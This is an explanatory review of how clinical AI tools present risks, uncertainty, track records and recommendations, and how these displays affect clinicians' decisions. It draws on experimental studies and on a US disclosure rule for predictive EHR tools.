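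A model that must justify whatever diagnosis it is given will tend to fall in the top row. References can fall there too if nobody opens them. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, participants were much more likely to accept wrong advice when it had a citation. Clinicians can treat a citation as evidence only after they read the source and find that it applies to the patient.

To get closer to the bottom row, an explanation has to make claims that the clinician can check against something other than the AI's output, such as the scan, a lab result or the patient's own account. Those claims should also help distinguish the proposed disease from the main alternatives. For a suspicious mole, "the two halves differ" is weaker evidence than a feature that harmless moles rarely have. The display could also show the strongest finding against the diagnosis, and similar images from patients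 who turned out to have something else. These changes are meant to address weaknesses in the displays tested so far, but they need their own trials.

Clinicians also need the knowledge and time to check the explanation. Jabbour's participants had a useful clue on the screen and mostly failed to benefit from it. If clinicians can't realistically check an explanation, a hospital may still choose a persuasive display because the AI is usually right. It should then judge the system's safety by the errors its clinicians miss, rather than assume that explanations will prevent those errors.

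## How should a predicted risk and its uncertainty be shown?

Many systems give the clinician a probability instead of a diagnosis. Suppose software estimates that a patient on a hospital ward has a 12% risk of a bloodstream infection, which doctors would treat with antibiotics. The same estimate can appear on the screen in at least six ways:

| Format | What the clinician sees | What it adds | What it hides |
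|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 12% | The size of the risk | Whether 12% is high enough to act on |
| Natural frequency | 12 in 100 patients like this one | A reminder that 88 of the 100 have no infection | Who counts as "like this one" |
| Colour band | Amber (10–30%) | Speed | The difference between 11% and 29%, and who chose the limits |
| Rank | Third of 30 on the ward | Whom to see first | The size of the risk, since third place could mean 1% or 60% |
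| Trend | 4%, then 8%, now 12% | Whether the risk is rising | Whether the patient changed or only the data did |
| Recommendation | "Start antibiotics" | An action | The risk, and how much risk justifies treatment |

Natural frequencies, which count people instead of giving rates, help most when a clinician has to combine several numbers. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) asked 874 doctors about a patient who might have an invented disease. Her chance of having it was 50% before she tested positive on a blood test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 patients with the same initial chance, 300 of the 500 with the disease would test positive, and so would 50 of the 500 without it. The probability that she has the disease is therefore 300/350, or 86%.

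Only 11.8% of the doctors who read a text summary of the test's accuracy got this right, compared with 35.3% of those who also saw a tree diagram of the 1,000 patients and 39.9% of those who had a graph from which to read the answer. Doctors with the tree or the graph were also somewhat more likely to treat her (about 65%, compared with 56%), apparently because more of them had a good estimate of the probability. But software that displays "86%" does the calculation for the doctor, so the trial is better evidence for using frequencies to explain a test result than for replacing "12%" with "12 in 100".

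Relative figures can mislead even when they are accurate. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of GPs said they would take a drug that cut their 10-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect. A display that gave our patient's risk as "three times the ward average" would have the same fault, because that could mean a risk of 12% or 0.3%.

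A percentage also needs a time period. *Development and Usability of ADappt* describes a tool that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to dementia. For one fictional patient, a 67-year-old woman, the tool gives a 13% probability of progression within one year and 47% within three.

### What a trend adds

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a display built around a curve of the patient's predicted risk at each visit. The risk was of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis, or of preterm birth for women expecting more than one baby. Doctors consulted during the display's development had rejected single scores because the scores didn't show how the illness was progressing.

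The 16 participants, who included nurses and students, rated the curve of risk over time the most useful part of the system, at 83 out of 100. The preference was slight, since the lowest-rated part got 77. One nurse said, "Seeing the risk trend over time is far more valuable than a single score." But several participants found the chart "messy" or "overwhelming" when it also plotted lab results, and one obstetrician wanted percentages at set points in pregnancy, such as 28 and 34 weeks.

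Participants' confidence rose significantly with the system, but their accuracy didn't. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight people, each with five cases per condition. These participants were right in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%) with the system and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared the system with a plain summary of the patient's data, so the study also doesn't isolate the effect of the curve.

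A risk curve can also rise because of what clinicians do. In the first Epic sepsis model, for example, ordering antibiotics raised the score. A display could guard against misreading such a rise by marking which new result or order caused it.

### Is 12% really 12%?

A risk of 12% is useful for deciding on treatment only if the software is well calibrated. This invented example compares the same software's predictions with what happened to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

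| Predicted risk | Patients | Infections expected | Infections at hospital A | Infections at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 31 (5%) | 15 (2.5%) |
| 12% | 300 | 36 | 35 (12%) | 18 (6%) |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 29 (29%) | 15 (15%) |

Suppose the same software predicts risk for three groups of patients at two hospitals. At hospital A, the predictions are close to the true rates. At hospital B, the software ranks the groups correctly but predicts twice the true risk. A rank would be equally useful at both hospitals, but the percentage and any colour band based on it would be wrong at B. The AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, wouldn't reveal the problem. Hospital B could correct the display by rescaling the predictions to match outcomes among its own patients.

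Some scores look like percentages but aren't. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used an AI that scored three diseases from 0 to 100. They adjusted the scale so that 50 was the cut-off for a positive diagnosis of each disease, and a colour bar ran from "unlikely" to "likely". This makes the scores easy to compare, but a clinician who read 50 as a 50% probability could be wrong.

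### When is a risk high enough to treat?

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

If treating a patient who would have the event brings 9 units of benefit (B), and treating one who wouldn't brings 1 unit of harm (H), the treatment threshold is H/(H + B) = 1/10, or 10%. Among 100 patients with a 12% risk, treating everyone brings 12 × 9 = 108 units of benefit and 88 units of harm, so treatment is worthwhile on average. At a risk of 8%, it brings 72 units of benefit and 92 of harm, so it is not worthwhile on average.

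The same 12% risk can justify a different decision for another patient. If that patient has reacted badly to antibiotics before, H might be 2, which raises the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%. The doctor should then hold off on antibiotics or order another test, though the formula doesn't include testing as an option.

A label that turns from green to red at 10% therefore implies that B is nine times H, while a limit of 20% implies that it is four times H. Whoever sets the limit chooses this ratio, perhaps without realising it. Zhu's team set their system's decision threshold by maximising an F-beta score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. Beta determines how much sensitivity counts relative to PPV, so choosing it means weighing missed cases against false alarms.

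Showing only a percentage leaves H and B to the clinician, who can ask the patient about them. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, similarly distinguishes systems that recommend an action from systems that only describe. It adds that descriptions aren't neutral either. For example, software that predicts death within 30 days draws attention to survival, although a frail patient may care more about getting home.

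Clinicians may not want to work out a threshold for every patient. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a suicide risk tool, 11 participants (73%) preferred percentages to category labels, but participants also wanted clearer guidance on interpreting the percentages. A reasonable compromise would be to show the percentage next to the usual threshold, state the values of H and B used to set that threshold, and let the clinician change those values.

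The formula also requires an estimate of the treatment's effect. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a sepsis display that shows the predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under whichever plan the doctor picks. In the study, 25 physicians thought aloud while using this and other displays, and the analysis focused more on their reasoning than on the quality of their decisions. Such predictions need careful interpretation if they are based on data from past patients, because doctors may have chosen a plan for patients who were already sicker.

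### Instruction or description?

The best-known experiment on this choice concerns biased advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and randomly varied his race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

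Some participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, which was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. When the model's output was medical help, participants in the flag group saw no flag.

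The table gives odds ratios for clinicians' decisions to call the police, where 1 means no difference:

| Advice | African-American compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | AI suggested police compared with AI didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
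| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |

Clinicians showed significant bias with the biased instruction, but not with the biased flag or on their own. The last column gives the stronger evidence that the format mattered, because the 95% confidence intervals for the biased instruction (1.81 to 4.40) and the biased flag (0.57 to 1.33) do not overlap. For race, the intervals overlap considerably (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65).

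Flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased, so a format that protects clinicians from bad advice may also lead them to neglect good advice. The experiment doesn't show how much this would worsen decisions, because it measured disparities and agreement, not whether each decision was right. Participants also chose between police and medical help, which is quite different from choosing a drug.

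A direct replication of the result is hard to find, but other researchers already rely on it. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites it as a reason to show predicted outcomes instead of treatment recommendations.

In the closest recent test, however, clinicians made the best decisions when the AI recommended a treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a recommended treatment with a list of options to consider and a list of options to avoid, and found that the type of advice affected decision quality (p = 0.002). Compared with having no AI, the odds of a good decision were 1.69 times as high with the recommendation, 1.08 times with options to consider and 0.81 times with options to avoid, but none of these three differences was statistically significant.

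Clinicians who got recommendations did well even though always following them would have produced poor decisions. They may have found it easier to question a specific proposal. This finding is a good reason not to assume that less directive advice always leads to better decisions. It doesn't refute Adam's result, though, since all three formats concerned what to do and none simply described the patient's risk.

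A numerical risk estimate can also mislead clinicians. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, generated by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each case included the statement "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a short interpretation. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but in only 45.3% when it was badly wrong. Advanced residents' results hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The interpretations may also have influenced the residents, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the percentage.

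The researchers classed risks of up to 32% as low. A hospital that used that limit to decide on biopsies would be assuming that the benefit of finding a cancer is only about twice the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, and few patients would agree with that.

### An uncertain outcome and an uncertain model

A predicted 12% risk of infection expresses uncertainty about whether the patient has an infection. The estimate itself is also uncertain, because the true risk might be 5% or 25%. Researchers often call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, notes that developers often underestimate the value of communicating uncertainty.

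Suppose the estimate comes from 50,000 similar patients, of whom 6,000 had an infection. The 95% confidence interval is then 11.7% to 12.3%, entirely above the 10% threshold. If it comes from 50 patients, of whom 6 had an infection, the interval is about 6% to 24%. The best estimate is 12% in both cases, but with only 50 patients, more information could easily change the decision, so another test is more attractive. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the current patient differs from the earlier ones in some way the software can't detect.

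A prediction interval gives a range for something that staff can measure later, such as tomorrow's potassium level. It makes little sense for an infection, which the patient either has or doesn't have.

Clinicians often ask to be shown how uncertain a prediction is. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted "shades of confidence", and clinicians in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* wanted the software to notify them when not to trust it.

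The few experiments on showing uncertainty give little evidence that it improves decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spine scans. Seeing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds, but the results don't show whether they caught more errors. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), schedulers became less confident when they saw a forecast's uncertainty, and their confidence was unrelated to how well they did.

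In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from an AI that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI's wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. The study included no comparison without scores, so the scores may still have helped. But some of the wrong answers had low uncertainty scores, which would have falsely reassured anyone who relied on them.

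### Sets of possible diagnoses

When several diagnoses are possible, the software can list all the plausible ones. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. In a simple version, developers take some patients with confirmed diagnoses and note the probability the model gave each patient's true diagnosis. They then find the threshold that 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed, say 15%. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

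If the model gives pneumonia 80%, heart failure 12% and chronic lung disease 8%, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives them 45%, 35% and 20%, the list contains all three, and the doctor can tell from its length that the case is unclear. A list that always has five diagnoses, like the one that served radiologists badly in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doesn't show this difference.

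As long as new patients resemble the earlier ones, about 90% of the lists will include the true diagnosis. A hospital can ask for 99%, but *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that greater confidence requires longer lists. MIT EECS's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* notes that the lists can become too long to be practical. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the lists reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

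The guarantee is also an average, so it may not hold for the cases where doctors most need it. In one test on tissue images, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports sets that included the correct label for 91% of all samples but only about 75% of the least reliable ones. In a difficult case, "90% coverage" therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance that the patient's diagnosis is on the list.

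Conformal prediction sets made people more accurate in a randomised trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024), but the trial doesn't establish a benefit for clinicians. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that it remains unclear how the sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

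A simpler option is to show the probability of every candidate diagnosis. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians saw probabilities for seven kinds of skin lesion, and their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The software alone was 81% accurate. The experiment didn't test any other display, so most of the gain may come from having good advice rather than from how it was shown.

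### When the software declines to answer

Software can also abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, used conformal prediction to distinguish two types of lung cancer. If the software's list of possible diagnoses included both types, the case went to a pathologist. With a coverage target of 95%, the software abstained on about 15 patients, and the number it misclassified fell from 14 to fewer than 4. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, reduced errors on prostate biopsies from 2% to 0.1%, but the software flagged 22% of its predictions as unreliable.

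These figures describe the software's errors. Whether patients benefit depends on how well clinicians handle the cases it passes back, and simulations usually assume that clinicians decide those cases as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, using written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician first worked through three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

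For the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld, the results were:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding a prediction was better than showing a wrong one, because it prevented the extra unnecessary treatment that wrong predictions caused. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did when shown a wrong prediction. They seem to have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown for other diseases may also have distracted them.

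The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used decision support before recovered all the accuracy lost to wrong predictions, while the others recovered only 3 of 12 points. Training might help, though the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession. The system also used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

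A hospital that looked only at accuracy might accept the drop from 62% to 55%, which wasn't statistically significant. But the increase in missed treatments was significant, at 11 more for every 100 patients who needed treatment. If B is nine times H, as in the antibiotic example, those 11 missed treatments do as much harm as 99 unnecessary ones.

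## Should the display describe this patient or the system's track record?

A confidence figure describes a single prediction. A clinician deciding whether to believe it may also want to know how the software has done before, with similar patients or with everyone. For an AI that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, the three kinds of information might look like this:

| Kind | Example | What it leaves out |
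|---|---|---|
| Case-level | "Pneumonia, 90% confidence" | How often such answers were right for patients like this one |
| Group-level | "Right for 60 of the last 100 patients X-rayed in bed" | What else is unusual about this patient |
| Population-level | "90% accurate; trained on adults at three hospitals" | Which patients the AI gets wrong |

### How a 90% accurate system can be 60% accurate

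Most patients stand for a chest X-ray, but very sick patients have theirs in bed, which usually gives a poorer image. Suppose the AI has read X-rays of 1,000 patients, with these invented results:

| | Patients | AI right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| In bed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If doctors working alone are right 75% of the time with both kinds of image, they should usually follow the AI for patients who can stand. In intensive care, where nearly everyone is in bed, following it would make their decisions worse, so the 90% figure is misleading there even though it is correct.

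A confidence figure may not reveal the problem. If the software gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 90%, it would be perfectly calibrated for the hospital as a whole but badly overconfident for patients in bed. Staff would find this only by checking calibration separately for each group.

### Three ways to show a skin-cancer prediction

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of case-level displays in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They trained an AI to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, three malignant and four benign. Then 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, diagnosed images, first alone and then with one kind of help. For comparison, some of the help came from the answers of 511 earlier human raters.

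| Help | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven categories | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier raters who chose each category | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

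The successful displays probably helped because they matched the task. Participants had to choose among seven diagnoses, and "84% malignant" doesn't distinguish a melanoma from the other two cancers or precancers. Tschandl and colleagues note that this single probability might still be useful for deciding whether to do a biopsy. The similar images left participants to work out the diagnosis from the resemblance, and participants opened fewer of these images as the test went on. A second look can't explain the gain, because everyone saw each image twice and two of the displays produced no gain.

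Similar images show what other patients had but not whether the AI diagnosed those patients correctly, so they aren't a track record. In the later experiment by Xu and colleagues, all the similar images showed the condition the AI had predicted, so they couldn't signal a mistake.

The seven probabilities were persuasive even when they were wrong. For 155 of the participants, the researchers altered correct predictions so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3 points, and the altered predictions misled experts too.

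The same study contains a real example similar to the invented X-ray one. The AI was right 80.3% of the time on a public set of test images, but only 53.9% of the time on photographs that high-risk patients had taken of their own skin. Some of those photographs were of poor quality, and some showed kinds of lesion absent from the AI's training data. Newer models may be more accurate on such photographs, but a doctor would still need to know how the AI performs on that kind of image.

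### The experiment with 272 people

Wang et al. (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* for giving physicians group-level information. They base this on an experiment with 272 participants that tested five ways of communicating an AI's performance. According to the abstract, stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was "wrong but confident."

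*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment. The participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They read a few facts about a person, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after every guess whether it was right. The task was not medical, and the participants were not recruited as physicians.

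One group had no AI. The others all saw the AI's prediction. Of these, one group also saw its overall accuracy (80%), another saw its confidence in that prediction, and a third saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. The researchers chose the 40 cases so that the AI was right on 32. In four of its eight errors, the confidence and similar-case figures were below 80%, which gave participants a useful warning. In the other four, they were above 80% and falsely reassuring.

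The last three columns of the table give the odds that participants followed the AI, compared with those who saw only its prediction:

| What participants saw | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, low figures | AI wrong, high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
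| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 80%. Only the groups with the confidence or similar-case figures did better than that on average, which suggests these figures helped people decide when to disagree. But the similar-case group beat the prediction-only group by just 2.5 points, or one more correct guess in 40. A rough calculation from the published results gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 point worse to 6 points better. The statistically significant gains that Behzad and colleagues report are over the group without AI, which they recruited separately.

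The claim about confident errors is poorly supported. When the AI was wrong and the figures were high, people who saw the similar-case figure were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only the prediction. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence figure, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The similar-case figure may have done less harm than the confidence figure, but it didn't protect people from the AI's errors.

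The design also left out the cases where group-level information should matter most. The researchers chose only cases in which the confidence and similar-case figures were on the same side of 80%. This excluded, for example, a patient X-rayed in bed for whom the system had 90% confidence but a 60% record on similar cases. It is therefore still unknown whether a poor record can outweigh a confident prediction.

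Physicians might also respond differently because they often learn the true diagnosis days later, if at all, whereas these participants got feedback 50 times in about 15 minutes. Wang suggests that people learn when to trust an AI through exposure rather than explanation. If so, a display that worked after 50 rounds of feedback might help much less on a ward.

### Does overall accuracy matter to clinicians?

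*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some support for the finding that overall accuracy made little difference. In its small experiment, participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary AI systems. Stated accuracy had a small effect on trust (a coefficient of 0.10), compared with 0.71 for a familiar interface and 0.64 for agreement among colleagues. The study measured trust rather than decisions, but the result is worrying if clinicians act on that trust, because a familiar interface is not evidence that a prediction is right.

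Concrete examples may work better than percentages. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people followed fewer wrong predictions when they saw similar cases with the AI's prediction for each. Explanations of which features had influenced the AI didn't have this effect. If the examples also include the true answers, they can serve as a track record by showing users the AI's past mistakes.

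### Who counts as similar?

Every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose an 84-year-old with one lung has a chest X-ray in bed. From the same 1,000 invented patients, the display could report any of these figures:

| Past patients who count as similar | AI right | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Over 80 | 176 of 200 | 88% | 83–92% |
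| X-rayed in bed | 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–69% |
| In bed and over 80 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43–82% |
| In bed, over 80 and with one lung | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

The group in the last row resembles the patient most closely but is almost useless, because even a very poor system could get two answers right. Age hardly affects the AI's accuracy in this example, so matching on it mainly makes the group smaller. The group in the third row is the best choice, because being in bed affects accuracy a lot and the group has enough patients to show it.

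Behzad and colleagues automated this choice with a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained the tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes, and treated everyone who reached the same endpoint as similar. This is sensible because it groups people by what makes the AI fail. But the tree correctly predicted whether the AI was right only 66% of the time, and it needed a lot of data. The researchers trained it on roughly 138,000 people, or more than 500 for each of its about 259 endpoints. With the same tree, a hospital with 2,000 past cases would have about eight per endpoint.

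The record also has to come from patients who weren't in the AI's training data. The income AI was right for 90% of the people it had trained on but only 80% of new ones. Developers should also choose the groups with one set of patients and measure accuracy with another. Otherwise, a search through hundreds of small groups will find some where the AI did badly only by chance.

One remedy for small groups is shrinkage, which pulls each group's figure towards the overall average, more strongly when the group is small. A simple version adds 20 imaginary patients, for whom the AI was right 90% of the time, to every group. This raises the figure for the 100 patients in bed from 60% to 65% and lowers the figure for the two patients with one lung from 100% to 91%. *Learning Regional Uncertainty to Calibrate Predictive Models in Clinical Settings* uses a related method to make predicted probabilities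 less overconfident where a model is unreliable.

But shrinkage can hide a real weakness. If the AI was right for six of 10 patients with a rare disease, the same calculation gives 80%. Small groups often have little training data, so the AI's accuracy for these patients may really be about 60%. Showing the count ("right for 6 of 10 similar patients") would at least let the clinician see both the poor record and how little evidence there is.

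Accuracy may also be the wrong measure when few similar patients have the disease. A doctor looking at a flag needs the PPV for similar patients, which depends only on those the AI flagged. That leaves even fewer patients to count, and a software update can make the old record irrelevant.

### Fact sheets and the US disclosure rule

Population-level information usually comes in a fact sheet, often called a model card. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required much of this information for predictive tools in certified EHR software, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores. Developers must make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it.

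The rule reaches most of American medicine. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It covers any predictive tool that the EHR developer supplies as part of the certified product, even if another company built it, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains. (ONC is the federal health IT office that runs the certification programme.)

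Developers can put the information next to the prediction or behind a link, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), a summary from a health-technology association. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their leadership and EHR developers, "show me the source attributes!"

This requirement will soon end. ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, that removes the source attributes and a duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, which is December 27, with some parts following on January 1, 2027, so the old requirement was still in force in early December. The final rule is milder than the proposal in other respects. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, while the proposal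 would have removed 34, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed dropping the fact sheets. That criticism is fair at the bedside, because an overall accuracy figure barely changed decisions in the income experiment, and a doctor treating a deteriorating patient won't stop to read 31 items. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) found a similar mismatch in interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the AI's output, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures.

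But a fact sheet is more useful to the people who decide whether to install a tool, and they have time to read it. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, defined sepsis using billing codes, which would have been a good reason to test it locally before relying on it. A fact sheet alone wouldn't have been enough, since it could also have included the developer's flattering accuracy figures.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts after the rule takes effect, though a small clinic may have little bargaining power. Hospitals should also ask for results by patient group, with the number of patients in each. In the X-ray example, a fact sheet that listed only the 90% would be accurate, but an intensive care unit reading it would see no reason to keep the AI switched off.

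## When do clinicians overrule AI, and are they right to?

A hospital can easily count how often its clinicians override an AI. By itself, the count can't show whether they judged well, because it mixes rejections of wrong advice with rejections of correct advice. These two invented wards each received 100 recommendations, of which 80 were correct:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 76 | 62 |
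| Correct advice rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 | 18 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Appropriate responses | 92% | 64% |

Clinicians on wards A and B override the AI at the same rate, but those on ward A catch most of its errors, while those on ward B mostly reject good advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides (20.8% of all trials) were mistakes. People followed 67.8% of correct advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the most detailed one, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Appropriate responses, meaning following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people followed the AI more often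 and it was usually right, even though they caught fewer of its errors.

A clinician can reject wrong advice and still make the wrong decision. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms and were wrong in 70% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases, since there are more than two possible ratings for a mammogram.

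### When clinicians follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

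Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on each of those cases by about 28 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends less on GPT-4o's age than a test of the model's own mistakes would. But every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

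Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that inaccurate information from any source is known to have a similar effect. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also miss the diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

Researchers could separate the two accounts by giving another group of physicians the same errors, word for word, but attributing them to a senior colleague. If this group did just as badly, the problem would be wrong information in general. If it did better, the difference would be the extra harm from believing that the advice came from an AI. The trial also needed a group without advice. Its comparison group received correct advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from the errors with the loss of any help the correct advice gave.

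An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, included a control of this kind and supports the reply. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written. Some of the advice was wrong, and some was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. But the label did matter in a follow-up with correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

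Training about AI may do little if doctors have trouble with wrong information from any source. Whether the problem is specific to AI matters less to the patient, who gets the wrong diagnosis either way. An AI error can also spread further, because one faulty model may show the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital.

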